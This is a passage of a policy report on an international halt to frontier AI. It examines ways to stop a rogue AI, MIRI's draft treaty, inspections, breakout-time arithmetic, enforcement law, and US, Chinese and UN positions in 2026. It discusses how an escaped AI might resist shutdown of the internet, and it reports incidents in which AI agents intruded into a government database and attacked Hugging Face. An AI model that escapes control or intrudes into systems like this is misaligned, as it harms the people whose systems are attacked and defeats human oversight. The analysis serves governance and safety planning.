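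The most destructive method would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attack might still fail, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and many large data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people would need to survive and fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

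Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would be very hard to achieve. The US government might find it easiest to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because American organisations run most of them and organisations in allied countries run the rest. But many other computers keep copies of their data, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

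The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One kind would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another would find the AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because the defenders could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has shown that these tools would work, and software powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control.

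The size of large models may give defenders an advantage. Each copy of the 400-billion-weight model needs a couple of specialised servers, so it could not run unnoticed on millions of ordinary laptops as a computer virus can. Cloud providers could look for unexplained use of AI chips and disconnect the machines involved. This would become less effective as smaller models became more capable.

Responders would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials needed to establish this before they could shape an international response. Hugging Face faced the same problem on a small scale in July.

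Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, but says they would probably be better when responders know where the AI is running. Using them would require help from companies and governments in many countries. He recommends arranging that help before a crisis, because there may be no time to negotiate during one.

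## Drafting the agreement and answering breaches

Countries that want to halt dangerous AI together must agree in writing on who decides, who may inspect and what happens to a member that cheats. MIRI's draft agreement, the most complete attempt so far, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues offer its 15 articles as an example and expect real negotiators to split them across several agreements.

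Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about AI make international legal efforts urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the earlier racing game, though, holding back was rational only if others were likely to notice cheating and respond to it. Much of the drafting is meant to create those conditions.

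### A US–China core or a UN body

MIRI's draft gives control to an Executive Council with two founding members, the United States and China, which can admit others if both agree. A technical body does the daily work, such as tracking chips and approving training runs. The Council appoints its director-general for four years and can recall them. Other countries can join the agreement but have no vote. Council members fund the regular budget.

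The case for this arrangement is that the two countries do most frontier development, and two governments can change a rule faster than 190 can. But they could not leave other countries out for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

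Others want the United Nations to lead. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, calls for an international AI agency. The version on Singapore Law Watch concedes that UN processes are slow but notes that every country is represented. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, add that governments have managed global risks before. Üzümcü has experience of that work because he used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate. MIRI has also written a version closer to the UN model. *Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would create an international agency and share its costs on a scale derived from the UN's.

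A middle course is a framework convention, a general treaty that countries later fill in with detailed protocols. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes adopting one quickly and adding protocols on the most urgent problems. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and binding limits in 1987. They adopted a climate convention in 1992, but the first binding emissions cuts took effect only in 2005.

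Starting with a US–China core seems more realistic, because no halt would work without both countries. But the draft doesn't guarantee a seat to any other country, even the Netherlands, whose lithography machines the plan depends on. Taiwan is an even harder case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

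### Vetoes, votes and surprise inspections

The Council can act only if both members agree, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. A summary MIRI published in May 2026 keeps that veto. Neither superpower would be likely to join a body that could outvote it on national security. But vetoes are more likely to block action as a council grows. If each of five members independently has a 90% chance of supporting a necessary measure, all five will support it only 59% of the time, while at least four will 92% of the time.

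The veto weakens challenge inspections most. These are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Under the draft, any member can request one, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the inspected country must approve the inspectors. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own secret data centre.

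The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Even so, no country is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. A right to inspect may deter some cheats, but governments seem reluctant to accuse each other.

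Syria offers a direct comparison of vetoes with votes. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an investigation into who had used chemical weapons there. The next year, members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let their own inspectorate identify those responsible.

MIRI's draft has some protection against an obstructive superpower. The United States and China would each run their own verification programme, receive everything the technical body learned and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. Both would also have inspectors at declared sites. The veto therefore matters mainly at undeclared sites, where a serious cheat would work. Drafters could fix this by barring members from voting on inspections of themselves. With only two members, the accuser would then decide alone, which is another reason to give other countries seats.

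### Why a country would join

Under the draft, only members could buy AI chips and the machines that make them, or run large clusters, which would be supervised. MIRI proposes that members also share computing power for socially beneficial uses, and that rich members help poorer ones with the cost. Countries outside the agreement would face import bans on their AI services. Members could also prosecute researchers who moved abroad to do banned work, and would fund safer jobs for people leaving AI development.

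These terms should persuade most small countries to join, since they have few chips and depend on trade with the United States or China. The terms would have less effect on a country that already owned a large stock of chips. An embargo would eventually weaken such a country, because chips wear out and become obsolete within several years, but the country could train a dangerous model long before then. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with large stocks join.

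### What three older treaties achieved

Treaty drafters borrow heavily from earlier agreements. Miotti, for example, based a proposal partly on the nuclear and chemical treaties. Three earlier agreements show what worked.

| Treaty | Most relevant provision | Record | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology | 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons outside it, and North Korea left | People can copy model weights but not uranium, and a single failure might be irreversible |
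| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Members declare and destroy their weapons under inspection | 193 parties destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining | Most armies no longer needed chemical weapons, whereas AI chips earn a lot of money |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1989) | Trade bans against non-members, and a fund for poorer members from 1990 | Every country joined, and use of the controlled chemicals fell by about 99% | Industry could switch to substitutes, and banned gases show up in the air |

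The Montreal Protocol has the best record and the most useful voting rule. A two-thirds majority of members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind even those who voted against them. An AI agreement would need a similar rule if better algorithms kept making its limits obsolete. But the ozone treaty also benefited because breaches can be detected in the atmosphere, and a secret training run could not be detected that way. In 2018, scientists noticed unexpected emissions of a banned gas from atmospheric measurements, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

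The nuclear comparison is closer because the same materials can serve civilian and military purposes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five agreements on such technologies and lists inspecting facilities among the IAEA's core powers. But uranium has to reach a measurable level of enrichment before it is suitable for a bomb, while benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work, as Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

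The nuclear treaty also divides its members into countries that may keep nuclear weapons and countries that may not build them. MIRI's draft would be fairer in one respect, because the ban on large training runs would bind the United States and China too. But both countries would keep their vetoes, and their companies would keep the best existing models.

Scher and colleagues are careful about all this. They say that precedents show such mechanisms are feasible, not that they will work for AI.

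### Starting at once or on a trigger

The draft has no article on entry into force, which is a serious omission because the rule can decide whether a treaty ever applies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by only 11 countries, as long as they accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect in under 16 months. An AI agreement could similarly take effect once the United States, China and countries with, say, 90% of the world's AI chips had ratified it.

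The IAEA's statute took effect nine months after countries signed it in 1956. An article in Just Security overstates this delay when it warns that AI cannot wait for a decade-long ratification like the IAEA's. Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally before it is formally in force, as Syria did with the chemical weapons treaty in 2013.

Under MIRI's draft, the training ban would apply immediately, but countries would have 120 days to register their chips and move them to monitored sites. In that time, ten thousand chips could perform 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the 2024 model in the earlier example needed. Scher and colleagues mention starting with the largest data centres instead, giving those with more than 100,000 chips only ten days. Drafters could also require the biggest clusters to stay switched off until inspectors arrived.

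Others would delay the halt until there was evidence of danger. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty under which members would pause AI once government AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. The full proposal is in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). More governments might accept a halt if they gave up nothing until the evidence arrived. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid global progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, and a treaty with a trigger would be ready for one.

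Much then depends on who can trigger the halt. Suppose two institutes each have a 70% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of each other. If either can trigger the halt, they catch 91% of real dangers but raise a false alarm 19% of the time. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 1%, but they miss 51% of real dangers. MIRI objects that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a trigger may come too late.

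The two approaches can work together if inspections begin immediately and only the halt waits for a trigger. MIRI sketches a gradual route, though it calls this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines of communication, warn each other before large training runs, and test inspection methods before accepting any limits.

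### Leaving the agreement and lifting the halt

A member could leave MIRI's agreement if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, the same test as in the nuclear and chemical treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the nuclear treaty and 90 days for the chemical one. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still use force against it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence.

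A government that left the agreement to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. A determined government can also get around the rules for leaving, as North Korea did with the nuclear treaty. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended that notice a day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day, and it tested its first bomb three years later. An AI agreement should say that the full notice period starts again if a country suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger measures, such as chips that need several countries' permission to keep running, or placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

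The draft has no end date. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and agree that their methods work for superintelligence
- there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- a globally monitored project carries out further development cautiously

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The articles contain none of these conditions and leave the decision to the Council. Either the United States or China could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely, even if every other country thought the conditions had been met.

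A fixed term would have the opposite problem, because any member whose consent was needed for renewal could end the halt by refusing. Members might also stockpile chips as the end date approached. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. One compromise is to let a majority decide on extension, as in the nuclear treaty, which originally ran for 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995.

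MIRI's draft requires a review conference every three years. Drafters could strengthen this by writing the conditions for raising the training limit into the agreement, asking independent scientists to report on them at each conference, and raising the limit in steps as the conditions are met. Members could then stop at any step if something went wrong.

### Breakout time

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how fast a cheat could work. Breakout time is how long a country that cheats needs to produce a forbidden system. For the training run alone, it is

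breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips perform 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

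Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model, so the columns are only examples. A real project would also need staff, data and probably several attempts. But a cheat could save time by starting with an existing model. Ten thousand chips would reach the draft's limit on further training, 10²³ operations, in about seven hours.

Inspectors have to discover the run early enough for somebody to stop it:

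time between inspections + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Suppose the decision takes six days (the draft's five for an explanation plus one for access) and stopping the chips takes another week. If 10²⁵ operations were dangerous, inspectors would have to visit a site with 10,000 chips at least every 16 days. If the danger began at 10²⁶, they could wait about nine months between visits. Scher and colleagues assume more efficient use of the chips, which would cut the time to reach 10²⁵ operations to 12 days. That is less than the 13 days needed to decide and stop the chips, so the site would need permanent monitoring.

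Regular visits cannot help if inspectors don't know that a site exists. If they had a 10% chance of finding a hidden site each week, they would discover 99% of projects that lasted 290 days but only about 35% of those that lasted 29 days. Better algorithms would shorten breakout times further. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 290 days now would take 32 days two years from now.

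Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time far more than extra inspections could. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, but their agreement lets the Council limit chip production. Keeping existing chips makes the agreement easier to accept but leaves much less time to respond to a breach.

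### The ladder of responses

The draft sets out increasingly severe responses, which a country can speed up in an emergency.

| Step | What the draft allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The accused must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain within five days | 10,000 chips could exceed the training limit before the answer is due |
| Inspection | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Either Council member can veto it |
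| Orders | The Council can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips | A Council member can veto orders against itself |
| Economic pressure | Sanctions, trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans | Often takes years to work |
| "Protective Actions" | Cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes | Could start a war |

Sanctions and chip embargoes suit slow violations. An embargo would stop a country from adding or replacing chips, but not from using those it already had. Sanctions also work better as a threat than as a punishment. They badly damaged North Korea's economy, yet the country has carried out six nuclear tests.

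Drafters can at least prevent a veto from delaying sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could allege a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a veto could only block that vote, it could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, so the sanctions were formally restored without every country applying them. The 30-day wait would also give 10,000 hidden chips about enough time to perform 10²⁵ operations.

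### What international law says about force

MIRI's summary describes the last step as narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence, for use if other methods fail. A member could act on "credible evidence" without the Council's prior approval. The draft bases this on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says the speed and scale of the threat may require countries to act pre-emptively.

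Using force to stop a training run and calling it self-defence would stretch the UN Charter a long way. Article 2(4) bans the use of force between states. Article 51 preserves the right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but far fewer would include a danger that is still developing. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Countries have attacked nuclear facilities since, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, but such attacks do not by themselves make the practice legal.

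An AI agreement could not easily change this, because the Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Members could agree in advance to let others disable their chips, which would strengthen the legal case for doing so, though lawyers might dispute whether that consent would still hold if a member later refused. Countries outside the agreement would not have given this consent.

The safest legal route is the Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat to international peace and impose duties on every country. In 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, and it could impose a similar duty to prevent unauthorised superintelligence projects. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto action against themselves.

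### Whether enforcement could start a war

Critics of a halt worry that enforcing it could itself cause a catastrophe. As with deterrence by sabotage, a mistaken strike on a data centre could lead to retaliation before anyone had established the facts. MIRI's proposed ban would apply to countries with nuclear weapons, which makes such a mistake especially dangerous.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it, so clear rules make war less likely. They set deadlines of hours and days so that countries might wait for a ruling before acting. Force would be a last resort, and a country that used it would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. Members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

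Clear rules would probably prevent some misunderstandings. The promise not to retaliate is much less convincing, since a government whose territory had just been bombed would be under strong pressure to break it, and a non-member would never have made it. Iran responded to the June 2025 strikes with missiles. It also suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so the attacks made it harder for inspectors to establish what remained of its nuclear programme.

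The decision to strike also depends on disputed probabilities. Let *e* be the chance that the evidence is right, *c* the chance that the project would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that a strike stops it. If *w* is the chance that the strike starts an equally disastrous war, striking reduces the overall risk only when

*e* × *c* × *s* > *w*

If the evidence is 80% reliable, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a strike works 70% of the time, a strike is justified only if the risk of war is below 5.6%. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the risk of war has to be below 0.56%. MIRI could answer that a higher risk of war is acceptable because even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whereas superintelligence might not. On either view, a strike on a small, isolated state is much easier to justify than one on a nuclear power. The United States and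 China would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections and mutual interest to restrain each other.

### Safeguards against the countries in charge

A system that can stop dangerous AI can also be used to weaken rivals. MIRI's draft limits force to preventing superintelligence and forbids using it as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The Council reviews each use of force afterwards. Inspectors may not remove data from training sites. Whistleblowers can report violations anonymously, and members must offer them and their families asylum.

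That review is weak against the United States and China, the two countries most able to use force. The Council decides by consensus, so either could veto a finding that it had acted improperly. Barring a member from judging its own actions would help, but only if the Council had more than two members.

The veto also gives other countries little protection if the two superpowers agree. The draft lets the Council use remote controls in chips to disable them when nobody can verify compliance. Neither superpower could do this to the other without its consent, but together they could switch off India's data centres or threaten to. They could also amend the whole agreement without a vote by the other members. Rotating seats, an independent court and a requirement that shutdown orders expire within weeks would make abuse harder. Each would also slow the Council down, so a drafter might let it act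 first and require a wider vote to continue a shutdown.

The agreement would also need to protect people inside member countries. The draft would have governments monitor where some AI researchers work, and the United States and China could interview them and place auditors in certain organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 people work on research at leading AI companies. They also suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The draft does not yet give researchers a clear definition of banned work or the right to challenge an accusation in court, and they would need both.

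Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the current path is worse because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. Someone who doubts either would see the surveillance as an immediate harm with a much less certain benefit.

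## Where governments stand

No halt would work without the United States and China, and neither government has proposed one. Between September and November 2026, they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. They did not agree to limit what anyone may build, and the United States opposes any international body that could impose such limits.

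### The Security Council session of September 2026

France called the UN Security Council session on 23 September while it held the Council's presidency. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

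Four outside speakers briefed the Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they wanted:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.
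- Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a common reporting system. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do. He warned against science-fiction imagery and wanted more open-source AI, to spread power more widely.

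Altman came closest to describing a halt when he said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. A treaty with this rule would stop any developer that lacked such evidence. But someone would have to judge the evidence, and at present the developer usually does.

France and Britain supported international rules. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom and wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. He said developers should not increase AI's abilities faster than people learn to understand and control the risks. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the companies that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)).

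Russia agreed that people must control AI but said each country should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. It also wanted any international dialogue to work by consensus, which would let a single government block a decision. Together with the American refusal, Russia's position makes a binding Council resolution very unlikely for now, since both countries have a veto.

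### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts that he took a similar position there a year earlier. The administration gives two main reasons.

The first objection is that international control would slow the spread of a useful technology. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". The White House instead offered other countries American technology, finance and technical help.

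The second is competition. The day before the Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)).

The argument from competition is weaker than it looks. If the United States is far ahead, a verified halt that let companies keep their existing models would preserve its lead. The argument is stronger if Washington expects the lead to grow, or doubts that anyone could catch China cheating. Better verification could reduce the doubt about cheating, but would not persuade a government that expects to win. The refusal is this administration's policy, and the stricter bills in Congress show that it is not settled American policy.

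### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but most designs for a halt depend on counting and tracking chips.

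Trump and Xi agreed to the mechanism at their summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that confirm a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", but both describe the same arrangement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the new working groups.

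The agreement leaves out most of what would make a channel useful. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The speed of a warning also depends on how quickly the company involved identifies the incident. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Washington could hardly have warned Beijing before 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators connected the agents to the attack.

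The recipient also has to believe the warning. Suppose Chinese analysts trace an intrusion to an American laboratory and think there is a 20% chance that it was an accident. Washington would always report a real accident, but they think it would also claim an accident in 30% of deliberate attacks. After a warning, the chance that it was an accident is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45%

If Washington also had to hand over logs that were hard to fake, and could get away with a false claim only 5% of the time, the figure would be 83%. The two governments would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance on what evidence to send. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

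Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work. The new pledge concerns how armies use AI, so it would not restrict the training of more capable models.

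The United States and China continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At the summit, Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

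### What China says it wants

China has called for global AI governance more consistently than the United States has. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI should always remain under human control, calls for testing based on levels of risk, and supports discussing an international institution within the UN. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governance (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). In May 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that governance had to keep pace with the technology (Fu, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

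China, however, uses "governance" to mean development as much as restraint. The 2023 initiative defends every country's right to develop AI and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains. This clearly refers to American export controls. At the September session, Fu criticised exclusive technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models.

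In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The organisation would help countries cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate their rules and technical standards. It could eventually give developing countries more say than MIRI's two-member council would. But the proposal doesn't include inspectors, limits on training or the power to stop a project.

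China's response to a serious offer of a halt is hard to predict. Its calls for human control may be sincere, and its regulators already have strong powers at home. But China risks little by making these calls while Washington refuses to negotiate. A halt would keep China in second place and end the release of its most capable open-weight models, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

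### What the UN's new bodies can do

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it has no right to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

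The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel presented a preliminary report there and that Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives, including a child safety pledge and a fund for AI. The dialogue can build support for rules but cannot make them binding. The dialogue and the panel deal only with non-military AI, so neither would cover a secret military project.

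They could still help prepare a treaty. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, gave governments a shared account of the evidence before they adopted the climate convention in 1992. An AI panel could do the same for the risk of losing control of AI, if companies shared enough information with it. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said the UN was not leading on AI but had not been shut out either (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

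### The G20 and Britain's plans

A few weeks before the Washington summit, all 20 members of the G20 group of large economies, including China and Russia, endorsed the American-backed Carolina Principles. These encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory agencies and work closely with companies to evaluate new technology. As of early December 2026, G20 leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at their summit in Florida in the middle of the month.

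The principles are not binding, and the EU endorsed them while continuing to enforce its AI Act. Still, they suggest that governments are not moving toward a halt, which would need new agencies with strong powers. They also show that China and Russia will sign a light-touch text when it requires little of them.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Miliband said Britain would make control of AI central to discussions and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. A president can set the agenda, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any standard it disliked. Britain may do better with modest goals, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Altman's and Bengio's requests would both require one.

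At home, the British government has been more cautious. Nine days before Miliband's speech, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The headline quotes the argument that American superintelligence would steamroll Britain anyway. This is a good argument for an international agreement but a weaker one against a national switch, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain could use emergency powers over its own data centres whatever other countries did.

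### Whether company leaders want real limits

Altman and Amodei have asked governments to regulate them, but experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

There is evidence for this. Both companies released new models within a week of calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". At the G20 meeting that endorsed the Carolina Principles, Altman called AI adoption non-negotiable for modern economies, and an Anthropic co-founder asked for faster data centre permits. Much of what the two chief executives requested at the UN, such as testing standards and incident reports, resembles work their companies already do, so it would cost them less than it would cost a smaller rival.

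The warnings may still have been sincere despite the new releases. In the racing game described earlier, a company that would prefer everyone to hold back still races when it has to choose alone. Some of the requests would also restrict the companies making them. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, which could include one of Anthropic's. OpenAI's training pause is also evidence of sincerity.

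Both motives are probably at work, and a legislator does not need to know which is stronger. It is more useful to see whether the companies support a specific law that sets limits they did not write and has someone else judge whether they comply. The companies give up nothing by making general appeals for cooperation, especially while the White House rejects global rules.

### Public opinion

Polls show broad support for caution, but the results depend on the question asked. These four polls were taken before the Hugging Face attack, so opinion may have changed since.

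| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How developers should approach superhuman AI | 64% said they should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it; 5% backed fast, unregulated development |
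| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether they would support particular AI laws | 87% for proof of safety before release; 60% for a ban on AI smarter than humans |
| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Whether they trust the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively | Medians of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China |

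Gallup's question is the fairest test of a trade-off because it gives a downside for each option, but it concerns safety rules rather than a halt. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64% in its poll combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who want proof of safety first. Few people would tell a pollster that they want technology that hasn't been shown to be safe. None of the pollsters asked whether people would accept foreign inspectors, higher prices or slower medical progress in exchange for a halt.

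Pew's result is awkward for a treaty run by Washington and Beijing, since most people in a typical country trust neither.

### The campaigns for a pause or a ban

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer paused. That May, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but didn't commit signatories to any action.

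The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed within months, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

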